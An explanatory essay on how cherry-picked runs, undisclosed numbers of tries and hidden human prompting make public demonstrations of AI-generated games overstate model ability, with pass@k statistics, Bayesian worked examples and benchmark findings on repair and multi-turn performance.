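# Cherry-picking and hidden prompting in public demonstrations of AI-generated software

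## What an AI demonstration claims and what it leaves unsaid

A demonstration is a public showing of something an AI model has made, offered as evidence of the model's ability. It is often a short video, a gallery of screenshots or a link that anyone can open. In the summer and autumn of 2026, demonstrations usually featured computer games. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* described gamers on X posting videos of games they had built with large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Many of the games resembled the shooters *Call of Duty* and *Counter-Strike*, with titles like "Claude of Duty"; others were about snowboarding, boat racing or exploring dungeons. Many makers credited Claude Opus 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, or the Chinese DeepSeek. Opus 5.5 set off another wave, and *Dał AI scenariusz gry, który napisał jako 10-latek*,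 on the Polish games site GRYOnline.pl, described people boasting of games that AI had made almost entirely from single commands.

People also play these games. *AI-Generated Games Platform Already Has 10 Million Monthly Users* (Zwiezen, 2026) reported on Astrocade, a website where anyone can make a small game with AI tools and publish it. According to the company, its audience had doubled in four months.

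Many of these games work, and a few are good. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described four browser games that he had built within a few weeks, without looking at the code, and had "genuinely enjoyed playing". He wrote that models had for some time been able to produce things that looked like games, but that in October the games became fun. Models can therefore make good games, but how much of that ability a stranger can infer from one clip depends mostly on what the clip's maker did before posting.

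### How a clip comes about

Suppose a hobbyist wants to show off a new model and decides to have it make a snowboarding game. Her first choice is the task, and this one favours the model because the game needs just a slope, one rider and some trees, and everybody recognises the genre. A trading game with a working economy would probably be harder to make and look worse on a phone. She then chooses the model and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and standing instructions and runs it in a loop.

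A modern coding model writes a game in many steps. In an agent loop, a program repeatedly lets the model act and shows it the result, with no new message from a person. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the loop in Codex, the company's coding tool, repeats until the model stops calling for tools and writes a message to the user.

The caption "Claude Opus 4.5 made this" can be true without telling viewers how the model was set up, which can determine whether a game is playable. An engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the same one-sentence request in two set-ups, and the caption would be true of both results. The request was for a program in which people could build and play their own retro games. When the model worked alone, the result looked about right, but the characters did not respond to any key when the engineer tried to play. In the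 second set-up, one agent expanded the sentence into a 16-feature plan, another built the program, and a third clicked through it as it ran and reported bugs. That game worked, although the engineer eventually got stuck at a wall too high to jump, and the program cost more than 20 times as much to produce.

The hobbyist now types her request. A run is one complete attempt by a model, from the first prompt to the final output. Two runs of the same request can produce quite different games. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, calls a run a "trial" and gives this variation as the reason for making several. The hobbyist makes six. Two of the games never load, three are dull, and the sixth has lovely snow, so she keeps the sixth. The denominator is the number of attempts that it took to get the success she shows, in this case six. If she posts the good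 game without saying how many others there were, she is cherry-picking. Selective reporting is the wider term for any choice of what to publish that depends on the result. It also covers her cousin, who made a single run, got a black screen and posted nothing.

The sixth game still needs work. She tells the model that the trees look flat and, after it revises the game, asks for the board to turn more sharply. Each message and the model's work in response make up one turn, so the finished game took three turns, including her original prompt. Multi-turn prompting means reaching a result through several messages, with each follow-up based on what the model has made so far.

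A single turn can hold a great deal of work. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, gave coding agents one written specification per game, with reference images, and let an automated pipeline do the rest; runs averaged about 1,000 calls to the model. (Some writers on agents count each of those calls as a turn, so figures from different authors may not be comparable.)

If the hobbyist had stopped after her first message, she could fairly have described the game as one-shot, which in posts like hers means that the maker sent a single message. The word has an older, largely unrelated use in machine learning, where a one-shot prompt contains one worked example of the task for the model to follow. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) includes a strict test of the newer sense, in which an agent gets one instruction in ordinary language and has to return a fully working browser game.

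Before the model starts, she puts two files in its folder, a 3D figure of a rider and a music track. When she records the game, she keeps to the middle of the slope, because near the left edge the rider drops through the snow. She cuts four minutes of play to 25 seconds of video. Then she writes the caption, "This model builds snowboarding games from one prompt." She doesn't mention the two messages she sent after the first prompt, perhaps because she thinks of them as polish. Most people would not consider any of this lying, except possibly the words "from one prompt."

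### Existence, rate and effort

The caption combines three claims: that the model did this once (the existence claim), that it usually does this (the rate claim), and that it did this with little human work (the effort claim). A maker can have excellent evidence for one and none for the others.

The easiest claim to establish is that a model has produced a given program at least once. This takes a program that runs and some record that the model wrote it, ideally a transcript of all prompts, model actions and outputs. Even a single success can be worth knowing about, however many other attempts failed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends setting an agent one long, realistic task and studying the attempt closely, on the ground that what is possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread. In the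 paper's own trial, an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and took it through Apple's review into the App Store. One run was enough to show that this could happen, but the paper warns that where the chance of success is low, a one-off success tells us little about a typical attempt.

Measuring a success rate requires repeating the same request with the same model and harness and counting every outcome, including failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate ordinary computer software, and starts from the observation that an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail when it repeats it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluates 15 models and finds that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Models that were much more accurate still gave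 inconsistent results from run to run. Both papers show that an agent can be capable of a task without completing it consistently, but they came out before the autumn's models and neither is about making games, so they don't give a success rate for a snowboarding clip.

Even a decent success rate can leave repeated success unlikely. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each run has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A success rate is also weaker evidence about tasks less like the one tested. Ten good runs out of ten would be strong evidence about the hobbyist's prompt, weaker evidence about snowboarding games, and not much evidence about games in general.

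To judge the effort behind a demonstration, readers need the supplied files, the harness, the bill and a transcript of what the person did. Kapoor and colleagues logged five human interventions in their app trial. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was needed because the agent could not find login details it already had. Without such careful records, they argue, headline results can overstate how far an agent worked on its own. Effort can also mean time or money. Setting up the trial took roughly eight hours of human time. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent about $975 more over ten days checking whether Apple had made a decision.

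Captions tend to give one of these quantities and omit the rest. *This game was made with AI in 30 minutes* (Dean, 2026) reported an experiment by Yuji Horii, the creator of the *Dragon Quest* series. The headline gives the time, but not how many messages Horii sent or how much he drew on his career in game design. *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (新智元, 2026), an excited report from a Chinese AI news outlet, said that one 3D game made from a single prompt cost $423 and used 690 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A bicycle-racing game cost $863. In such cases the person may have done very little work while the machine did an enormous amount. Original work can also require more from the person, and Axios noted that getting something that looks new may need "many, many turns".

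A demonstration can claim that a model "one-shotted" a piece of software and still give readers enough information to check the claim. *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) makes this claim about Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. Toumbourou prints the whole prompt and lists what else the model was given: the nephew's drawings of the heroes and twelve villains, a five-month-old version of the game from June, and access to separate image and sound generators. The model worked overnight, discarded most of the old code and had a playable game ready by morning. The family then asked for new moves and characters, and Toumbourou reports those requests too. Some readers may find "one-shotted" generous for a project that started with an earlier version, and the post includes the details they need to make that judgment.

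The viewer of the snowboarding clip has much less to go on. The video is evidence only that the model produced such a game at least once, and it is imperfect evidence, since footage cannot show who wrote the code. "Builds" is in the habitual present, as in "she speaks French", so it implies that the model does this regularly, when the real record is one good game in six. "From one prompt" adds a claim about effort, leading the viewer to expect a similar game from typing one sentence. On the hobbyist's own record, the more likely result is a dull slope or a game that never loads.

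Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, argued that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, especially when someone has cherry-picked the example to show off the model. His example was a popular drawing of a unicorn that GPT-4 had made by writing graphics code. He explained that a model can memorise examples or strategies from its training data without learning the reasoning needed to do the task robustly. He added that a failure is also poor evidence that a model lacks a skill, because models often fail at a task but do it consistently well once someone rewords the request.

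The first half of this needs adjusting for 2026. A working game of several thousand lines is better evidence than a unicorn, because many separate things had to go right and the model is less likely to have memorised all of it. The second half still holds. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of a hundred runs, the task itself is usually broken. People who share a clip of a glitching game as proof that models cannot make games are repeating the snowboarding viewer's mistake in reverse.

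### Why games became the showcase

ifanr's Chinese article *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026; roughly, "Why does every new model launch have to start with a game?") describes a move from pictures of a pelican riding a bicycle, an earlier favourite test, to playable browser games. Games suit launches because they spread easily online and test several abilities together: writing code, handling space, responding to the player, and managing state, which means keeping track of things that change, such as the score. ifanr adds that a prototype that runs is still some way from a commercial game, and that audiences ought to see the retries, costs and failures behind it.

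People can also judge games quickly. Almost anyone can see a snowboarder fall through a mountain in a half-minute video, but few people could tell from one whether a payroll program computes tax correctly. Players also notice things that tests of the code miss. Two of Bai and colleagues' four systems scored equally on functional tests, but when people played pairs of games without knowing which system had made each, one system's preference score was more than twice the other's.

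A video of a game is easier to fake than a playable link, which lets anyone check in seconds that the game exists. PC Gamer's *Tech investor declares 'AI games are going to be amazing'* criticized an earlier video from Matt Shumer, an AI investor, in which the stairs of a subway entrance led upwards and the player's gun kept changing shape. AI had generated the footage itself, and there was no game to play. Shumer replied that such clips were "glimpses of what's coming".

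Even honest footage of a real program leaves out a lot. *SWE-Game* (2026), another benchmark of AI-built games, compared two ways of checking 1,200 statements about 100 games, which people had already labelled as correct or defective. Checks that ran the game caught 94% of the defects, while an AI judge working from video caught about 75%.

The smallest of Willison's four games, Tree Appreciator, is a puzzle about spotting the differences between two computer-generated trees. Willison made it with a two-sentence prompt in an ordinary chat window, and he links to both the game and the transcript, so anyone can check that it works and how little he typed. To learn how often the same prompt would produce something as charming, people would have to run it many times and count the successes.

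## Showing the best of many outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. Results vary a little even when the software always picks the most likely token. When *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran small open models this way on school mathematics problems, with identical settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed. A model makes far more choices when building a game than when solving a mathematics problem, and an early choice, such as how to represent the slope, can affect everything that follows.

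Anyone who runs a prompt several times gets results of varying quality. The maker posts the best one, usually judged by looks. The posted game is real, but viewers are likely to take it for a typical result.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the probability that one run succeeds, and k the number of runs. One run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

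1 − (1 − p)^k.

Take a model that makes a good snowboarding game once in twenty runs, so p = 0.05. Someone who tries it once will probably be disappointed. Someone who tries it fifty times fails every time with probability 0.95^50, which is about 0.08, and so has a 92% chance of a game worth posting. (The sum is the same if fifty people try once each and only the lucky ones post.)

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's original Codex model, gives the standard way to estimate it. Putting the observed success rate c/n (c successes in n runs) into the formula in place of p gives the wrong answer on average. Suppose the true p is 0.5 and a tester makes two runs to estimate pass@2, which is really 75%. A quarter of the time both runs fail and the estimate is 0, half the time one succeeds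 and it is 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and it is 100%. These estimates average 62.5%, which is too low.

Chen and colleagues' estimator counts combinations instead:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Say a tester makes ten snowboarding games and four are good. There are 120 ways to choose three games from the ten, and 20 of those trios contain only bad games, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. In the two-run example the estimator gives 0, 100% or 100%, which averages to the correct 75%.

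Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 small programming problems in HumanEval with one try each, and 70.2% within a hundred tries. The chance of success varied widely between problems. If it had been 28.8% for every problem, a hundred tries would have solved practically all of them. Chen and colleagues give three examples, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, a hundred tries will more often than not all fail. Extra tries help only with tasks that the model can sometimes do, so even a clip chosen from fifty attempts is evidence that the model can sometimes do the task.

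### How much better the best one looks

Most games fall somewhere between success and failure, so the same calculation is also useful for graded quality. Suppose the quality of a model's games follows a bell curve. The best of 10 games will then be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If the games average 50 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15, the best of 10 will score about 73 and the best of 100 about 88. Most of the improvement comes from the first 10 runs, which cost little, so a presenter can easily mislead viewers about the model's typical quality.

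Selection also favours erratic models. A steadier model whose games averaged 60 points, with a standard deviation of 5, would be better for nearly anyone who wants a game, but its best of ten would score only about 68. A gallery showing the best of ten from each model would make the worse one look better.

According to HumanEval scores listed in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), Code-LLaMA-Python-13B solved more problems than OpenAI's code-davinci-002 within a hundred tries (94.1% against 92.1%) but fewer on a single try (43.3% against 47.0%). Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature also depends on the number of tries. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred, because higher temperatures make outputs more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is correct. A developer who plans to show only the best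 of a hundred outputs therefore has a reason to choose settings that make the typical output worse.

Benchmark scores can also be cherry-picked. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in software systems. With the weaker of two models, the Codex tool scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes, while a rival agent scored between 66% and 71%. Someone could make either agent look better by choosing which pass to report.

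### What an undeclared number of tries costs

Bayes' rule shows how much not knowing k weakens the evidence from a demonstration. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the evidence by dividing the probability of the evidence under one by its probability under the other. For example, the hypotheses could be that the model succeeds on half its runs (p = 0.5) or on one run in twenty (p = 0.05), and the evidence could be one good game.

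| Tries the maker could have made | Chance of a success if p = 0.05 | Chance of a success if p = 0.5 | Odds in favour of p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 |
| 6 | 26% | 98% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | 1.08 to 1 |

A viewer who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should be 91% confident in the stronger model after a success on one declared try. After a success from up to fifty undeclared tries, the viewer should be only 52% confident.

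Usually the viewer doesn't know which row applies. Suppose half of all makers post their only try and the other half would make up to fifty tries. An unlabelled success then favours the stronger model by only about 1.5 to 1. Makers who succeeded on their first try get almost no credit for it unless they say so and people believe them.

Disclosing every attempt can reverse which model the evidence favours. The hobbyist with the snowboarding game had one good result in six tries. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try would produce that record about 23% of the time, and a model with a 50% chance only about 9% of the time, so her record favours the weaker model by about 2.5 to 1. If the same game were presented as the result of a single try, it would favour the stronger model by 10 to 1.

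### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

People who depend on a model usually care more about whether it succeeds on all k tries than whether it succeeds at least once. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all of them succeed is p^k. This measure is usually written pass^k, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits it to Yao and colleagues (2024). Only four of the 120 possible trios from the ten snowboarding games consist entirely of good games, so pass^3 is 3%, while pass@3 for the same ten runs is 83%. Both figures are correct, so a company that wanted to impress people could publish only the 83%.

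The gap is smaller for current agents but still large. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a way of simulating how structures behave under load. Claude Opus 5 in a simple harness reached 96.5% when one success in three tries was enough and 77.1% when all three had to succeed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) had an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet repeat 87 tasks. It passed 24 at least once and 12 on every repeat. By the paper's estimate, close to a quarter of the variation in the agent's recorded scores was due to which run had been saved.

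*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), is the fullest treatment of this gap. The researchers started with popular posts on X and Reddit showing new models making elementary mistakes, then wrote similar questions. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A question qualified as a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain, easy for ordinary people and shocking for a leading model to get wrong.

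The finished test has 544 questions in families of four, each with a seed question and three variations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change such things as the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on the test. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% on a family score that allows failed tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%.

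The paper describes this as the difference between a ceiling and a floor. Ordinary benchmarks measure the ceiling, because they give models increasingly hard tasks and count a single success or the best of several attempts. People who want to hand over routine or critical work to a model need to know its floor. Among twelve of the models, ceilings ranged from 98.5% to 100% and floors from 18.6% to 92.4%. A gallery of each model's best answers would have made all twelve look about equally good.

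The seeds were openly selected because a model had failed on them, so the test doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Choosing questions that models get wrong only some of the time probably also widens the gap. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the test doesn't cover agents, so its floors can't be applied to games, although the engineering and Sonnet results suggest that agents have a similar problem.

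### Labels on the samples

A simple remedy is to print the number of tries, as OpenAI did in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It introduced GPT-2, which continued any text a person gave it, and showed eight samples that took 70 tries in total. OpenAI labelled the best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, "machine-written, 10 tries". Three of the others came from the first try and one from the second. A school essay on the American Civil War took five tries, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each.

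OpenAI also wrote that a good sample took "a few tries" and that on familiar topics about half the samples were reasonable, so readers could tell from the post that the unicorns were not typical. A label such as "25 tries" could mean that the first 24 were bad, or that someone made 25 and chose a favourite from several good ones. The first would imply a success rate of roughly 4%, while the second would give little information about the rate. The round numbers look more like batch sizes, but OpenAI didn't explain them.

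The labels also count tries only for the prompts that made it into the post. In a footnote, the company conceded that it had chosen the samples by hand and was "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed them "not too unrepresentative". Three months later it released about 250,000 outputs for each model and setting, so that outsiders could look at ordinary outputs.

Many image-generation papers print a grid of random or "uncurated" samples so that readers can compare the hand-picked images with the usual output. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), which introduced Google's Parti, is unusually frank about how its hand-picked images were produced. It marks many of them "selected" and explains that they are more than cherry-picked, because people had repeatedly revised the prompts after looking at the results. The paper calls this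 "growing the cherry tree". For one chain of prompts, it prints the best and worst of the eight top-ranked images at each stage, so even the worst had passed a first ranking.

Successful outputs are sometimes a small fraction of those generated. *Grimm in Wonderland* (2023) used the image generator Midjourney to illustrate five fairy tales, with successful pictures for at least five passages in each. This took more than 650 requests and over 2,600 images, or about a hundred images per success if each of 25 passages counts as one success. The prompts kept changing along the way, so this figure reflects human steering as well as selection.

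### When choosing the winner is fair

Selection is also an ordinary way of making good things. Photographers take hundreds of frames and exhibit one, and viewers accept this. If a user can easily make fifty attempts and pick out the good one, she gets the best of fifty, and a single-try score understates how useful the model is to her. When a computer can check a mathematical proof, the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

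This defence depends on how the outputs are checked. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt. When they used unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right answers) to choose among a hundred attempts at each problem, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. The hundred attempts included the correct programs in both cases, but most of the gain was lost without the tests.

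The check has to be accurate as well. Suppose one output in twenty is good, and a check accepts every good output but also one in twenty of the bad ones. Nearly half the outputs it accepts will be bad. Repeated runs also have to be affordable, and checking them has to be quick. At one success in twenty, a user needs twenty runs on average, which would come to $8,460 at the $423 that one of the autumn's 3D games reportedly cost. Checking that a game loads takes almost no time, but someone has to play as far as the fourth level to judge whether that level is fun. The defence therefore works well for code with good tests and for puzzles with known answers, and less well for most of the games that people post.

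Another defence is that a lucky result today shows what later models will do routinely. GPT-2 is an example, since it took ten tries to produce a page about unicorns that any current chatbot would write better on its first. But that example is itself cherry-picked, because people remember the early demonstrations that later models went on to match.

HumanEval offers a slightly better test. In 2021, Codex needed a hundred tries per problem to solve 70.2% of the set. By 2023, according to the survey of code models, Phind-CodeLlama was solving nearly as many, 69.5%, on a single try. The match may be partly luck. The two totals don't show whether the models solved the same problems, and the problems had been public since 2021, so they could have leaked into training data. Reported scores also vary between papers, according to the survey.

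*Free to Look, Free to Reason* gives more direct support, though it compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, rather than an older model with a newer one. The share of cases solved in at least one of three passes was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. The share solved on some passes but not all fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Sol's advantage was therefore probably mostly in reliably solving cases that Luna solved only some of the time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* found a similar pattern when it improved the harness but used the same model, with most of the gains coming on tasks that the model had already solved at least once.

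I would expect the preview claim to hold fairly often, then, but it is no guide to timing.

None of these studies tested whether a new model is more likely to solve a task on its first try if its predecessor solved it once in fifty tries than if its predecessor never solved it. Consistent failure by an old model is not a reliable guide to what its successor can do, since Bowman notes that scaling up the same training method five- or tenfold can produce a model that does well at a task the old one always failed. Even when a lucky result is followed by reliable success, the wait can be long, since *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that reliability has improved slowly.

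## Human prompting between the first attempt and the finished result

When a model makes a flawed game, the maker can run the prompt again or tell the model what to fix. The second method usually takes far fewer attempts. Suppose a snowboarding game needs five features, and the model gets each one right half the time. It gets all five right in one run in 32, so a maker who starts over after every failure needs 32 runs on average. A maker who plays the game, lists what doesn't work and asks the model to try those features again needs about four messages, counting the first. This assumes that the features are independent and that repairs don't break the working ones. Both makers end up with the same game, and a viewer couldn't tell from either clip that the model rarely gets all five features right from one message.

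### What a person's messages can add

Kulkarni's *Vibe Coding a Multi-player 3D FPS Game using AI* includes many of the prompts used to make a two-player browser shooter with nearly 5,000 lines of code. Kulkarni built the game over a weekend with two models from early 2025, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and played each new version before writing the next prompt.

Many of the messages are bug reports. Writing "now I am unable to move!" takes no programming knowledge, but somebody had to play the game to find the problem. Other messages pass on errors copied from the browser, such as one about a missing logo file. Some add a requirement missing from the first request, such as a display of the teams and the score. Others make design choices, such as black edges on a white background. At one point Kulkarni asked what to add next and then answered "Let's do option 2." Kulkarni also edited one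 number in the code by hand, the speed at which the view bobs as the player walks, and told the model that it was now good.

A person can also compare two versions and keep the better one, or go back to an earlier version when a repair has broken something else. Going back removes the model's mistake from the game. Even "ok works! what's next" confirms to the model that the last change succeeded and that the work isn't finished.

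The finished program shows almost no trace of the human prompting behind it. A bobbing speed of 3 looks the same in the code whether the model chose it or a person tried several values and typed in the best, and so does a working collision check, whether the model found the fault unaided or needed five messages about it. If the maker kept a version history, it would show how the code changed but usually not who noticed each problem, and a playable link gives visitors only the last version.

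### One defect left, or seven

Bug reports probably make the biggest difference, because models tend to be better at repairing defects than at finding them. Suppose a game has ten defects, and the model repairs 90% of the defects people report but finds and repairs only 30% of the others. If nobody reports any, seven remain on average. Each report lowers that average by 0.6, so one remains if people report all ten.

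The chance of a game with no defects differs much more. It is 0.9^10, or 35%, when a person reports every defect, and 0.3^10, or about six in a million, when nobody reports any. A viewer who sees the cleaner game and doesn't know about the reports will credit the model with the person's testing.

*GameXpert-Bench*, from researchers at Tencent and several universities, measures this difference. The researchers first studied complete records of people making games with coding agents. They sorted every exchange that changed a game into three categories by its main purpose: generating the first version, repairing defects, and optimising (improving a game that already works). These can come in any order, since an improvement may expose new defects. The benchmark has a separate track for each category.

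The repair track uses 50 unpublished game levels, each with more than 24 hours of human review. The researchers used small edits to put 19 to 27 defects into each level, and the effects often appear only during play. In one version of the task, the agent gets a numbered list of all the defects. In the other, it gets only the problems of taste and presentation and a warning that other strange behaviour remains, so it has to discover faults such as reversed controls itself. A program then plays the repaired game, and a repair counts only if the right behaviour has returned and the agent has broken nothing else.

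Scores for 17 combinations of model and harness spanned about 13 points with the full list of defects and about 38 points without it. Claude Opus 5 lost 7.6 points when the defects were hidden, while Tencent's own Hy3 lost 32.8. On a level with 23 defects, those losses would leave about two extra defects in Opus 5's game and seven or eight in Hy3's.

The table gives scores for some of the models. "Near-complete repair" is the share of tasks, with and without the list, on which a model repaired at least a given percentage of the defects, averaged over thresholds of 90%, 91%, and so on up to 100%. The repair figures are from runs in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The last column comes from the optimisation track.

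| Model | Near-complete repair | Points lost when defects were hidden | Score after six requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 94.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.7 | 8.4 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.7 | 10.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.6 | 78.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.2 | 31.1 | 47.2 |
| Hy3 | 6.0 | 32.8 | 68.9 |

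When nobody listed the defects, some agents never found them, and others found them but didn't fix them. On one task Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 with the list and 59.3 without it, because it treated inserted defects as deliberate design. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, found that an entire enemy system didn't work but treated repairing it as beyond "minimal changes", and its score fell from 100 to 26.9. A person's message can therefore give an agent permission as well as information, and in these two cases "yes, fix that too" might have been enough.

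The drops may understate what a person contributes, since even in the harder version the agent is told of some defects and warned of more. They may also overstate it, because real games rarely have twenty-odd defects at once, as the researchers acknowledge, and an agent may understand its own code better than code written by someone else. The drops were smallest for the strongest models, so models released since August 2026 probably need less of this help.

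The optimisation track starts from 17 playable games. For each game, every agent gets the same six requests, one at a time, about gameplay, levels, balance, art, interface and sound. One request is to stop a car from driving through walls. Another sets the numbers for a card game, including 70 starting health and a hand of five cards. The researchers kept human requests from the records where they could and had a model write the rest. Each agent continues from its own last version, and only the final game counts.

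Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on this track, but Kimi lost nearly twice as many points when the models had to find defects themselves. If one person steered both models and posted the results, viewers would have little reason to suspect this difference.

The researchers fixed all six requests in advance, so even this track leaves out part of what a person does. MiniMax-M3 left out a single closing tag while redesigning an interface, and its final game was a blank page. A person using the model would have seen the blank page immediately and told it.

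### Sessions with a count of turns and hours

In *A Game in a Day*, Awiszus, Dockhorn and colleagues describe trying to make complete games with as little human input as possible, in an experiment at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. In the first game, which Claude proposed, the player is a slowly sinking volcanic island. Claude built it in PICO-8, which imitates a very simple games console. The first version showed the island and its inhabitants, but nobody could play it because the cursor did nothing.

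A person then played each version and commented on it. Claude listed possible improvements, picked one and implemented it. After ten rounds, which took around two hours, the game was playable and "at times, even engaging". The same time and effort in Godot, a full game engine, produced a much worse game.

The group also had GPT-4o copy an existing game, which took 30 queries and about three hours. During that time, a person pointed out missing mechanics, wrong graphics, poor balance and errors in the code. For another game, a person made every design decision and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the code. That game worked within an hour. The researchers had deliberately chosen tools they were unskilled in, so they contributed testing and taste more than programming. They guessed that their sense of ownership was closer to that of a tester whose feedback the developers had heard than to a developer's.

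*AI-Driven Game Development with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a bachelor's thesis from Vienna (Popp, 2025), compared one long prompt with many short ones for making a 3D game about building with toy bricks. Popp first put the whole design into a single prompt. The code didn't start, and after many rounds of debugging the game ran but was unplayable, with bricks that flew apart when stacked. She then started over by asking for only a ground plane and a movable camera, and added one feature at a time. After 585 prompts she had a working game. She averaged 26 prompts a day, which implies about 22 days of prompting.

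Some of her messages only reported what she saw, such as bricks landing half a unit off centre. Others came close to programming. One told the model exactly how far a brick should drop when the player pressed the space bar, and included worked examples and a formula for the clearance the brick needed. The model made errors on about 5% of the prompts about the interface and nearly 19% of those about advanced brick placement.

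Popp concluded that prompts alone can produce a playable game if a person proceeds step by step. This slightly overstates what the prompts did, since she also made the 3D bricks herself and maintained a settings file by hand. The two methods were also used for slightly different games, because the long prompt specified towers that topple realistically, and she later replaced this requirement with simpler rules.

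The thesis is now mainly of historical interest, because someone making a game today can probably get a playable version from the first message and use later ones to improve it. In 2026, *GameXpert-Bench* gave agents a single request for each of 97 games, and Claude Opus 5 scored 94 out of 100 for delivering the essential features and 72 for extras.

A person can also do most of the work before the first message. On 2 January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted that her team had been trying since the previous year to build a system for coordinating many AI agents. She wrote that Claude Code, working from her description of the problem, took an hour to produce what the team had built the year before. Willison (2026) quotes this post and her follow-ups, in which she said the result wasn't perfect and she was still iterating on it. Her description was three paragraphs long,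 contained no confidential details, and was intended to produce a toy version based on existing ideas.

Two days after her first post, the engineer added that Google had built several versions of the system over the year and that none was a clear winner, according to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026). She said a coding agent given "the best ideas that survived" could produce a decent toy version in about an hour. The year had therefore gone largely into finding out which ideas were good.

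In *The Influentists*, Carette (2026) treats the episode as an example of "hype first and context later", in which a prominent engineer makes a dramatic claim and explains the hidden expertise only after people have reacted. That is a fair description of the first post, in which Dogan invited readers to compare an hour with a year. But she supplied the context herself within two days, and part of it favours the tool. She said that she hadn't prompted in depth about design choices, that Claude Code had made some good recommendations, and that the quality surprised her. Without the prompt and the code, outsiders can't tell how much of the design came from her. The number of prompts wouldn't show this either, because someone who has already tried the alternatives can put decisions from a year of work into three paragraphs.

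### When extra turns do harm

Extra messages don't always help a model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing a Python function or a database query, into pieces. A simulated user, itself a language model, revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. When the researchers instead listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions as pieces explains little of the loss.

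Scores fell much less in the best conversations than in the typical one. They dropped by 16% at the 90th percentile, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. According to Laban and colleagues, models try to give a complete answer too early, guess the details they haven't been given, and then rely on the wrong answer when the real details arrive. If the hobbyist mentions only in her fourth message that two people should be able to race, the model may already have built everything around one rider. Repeating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it scored when it had everything from the start.

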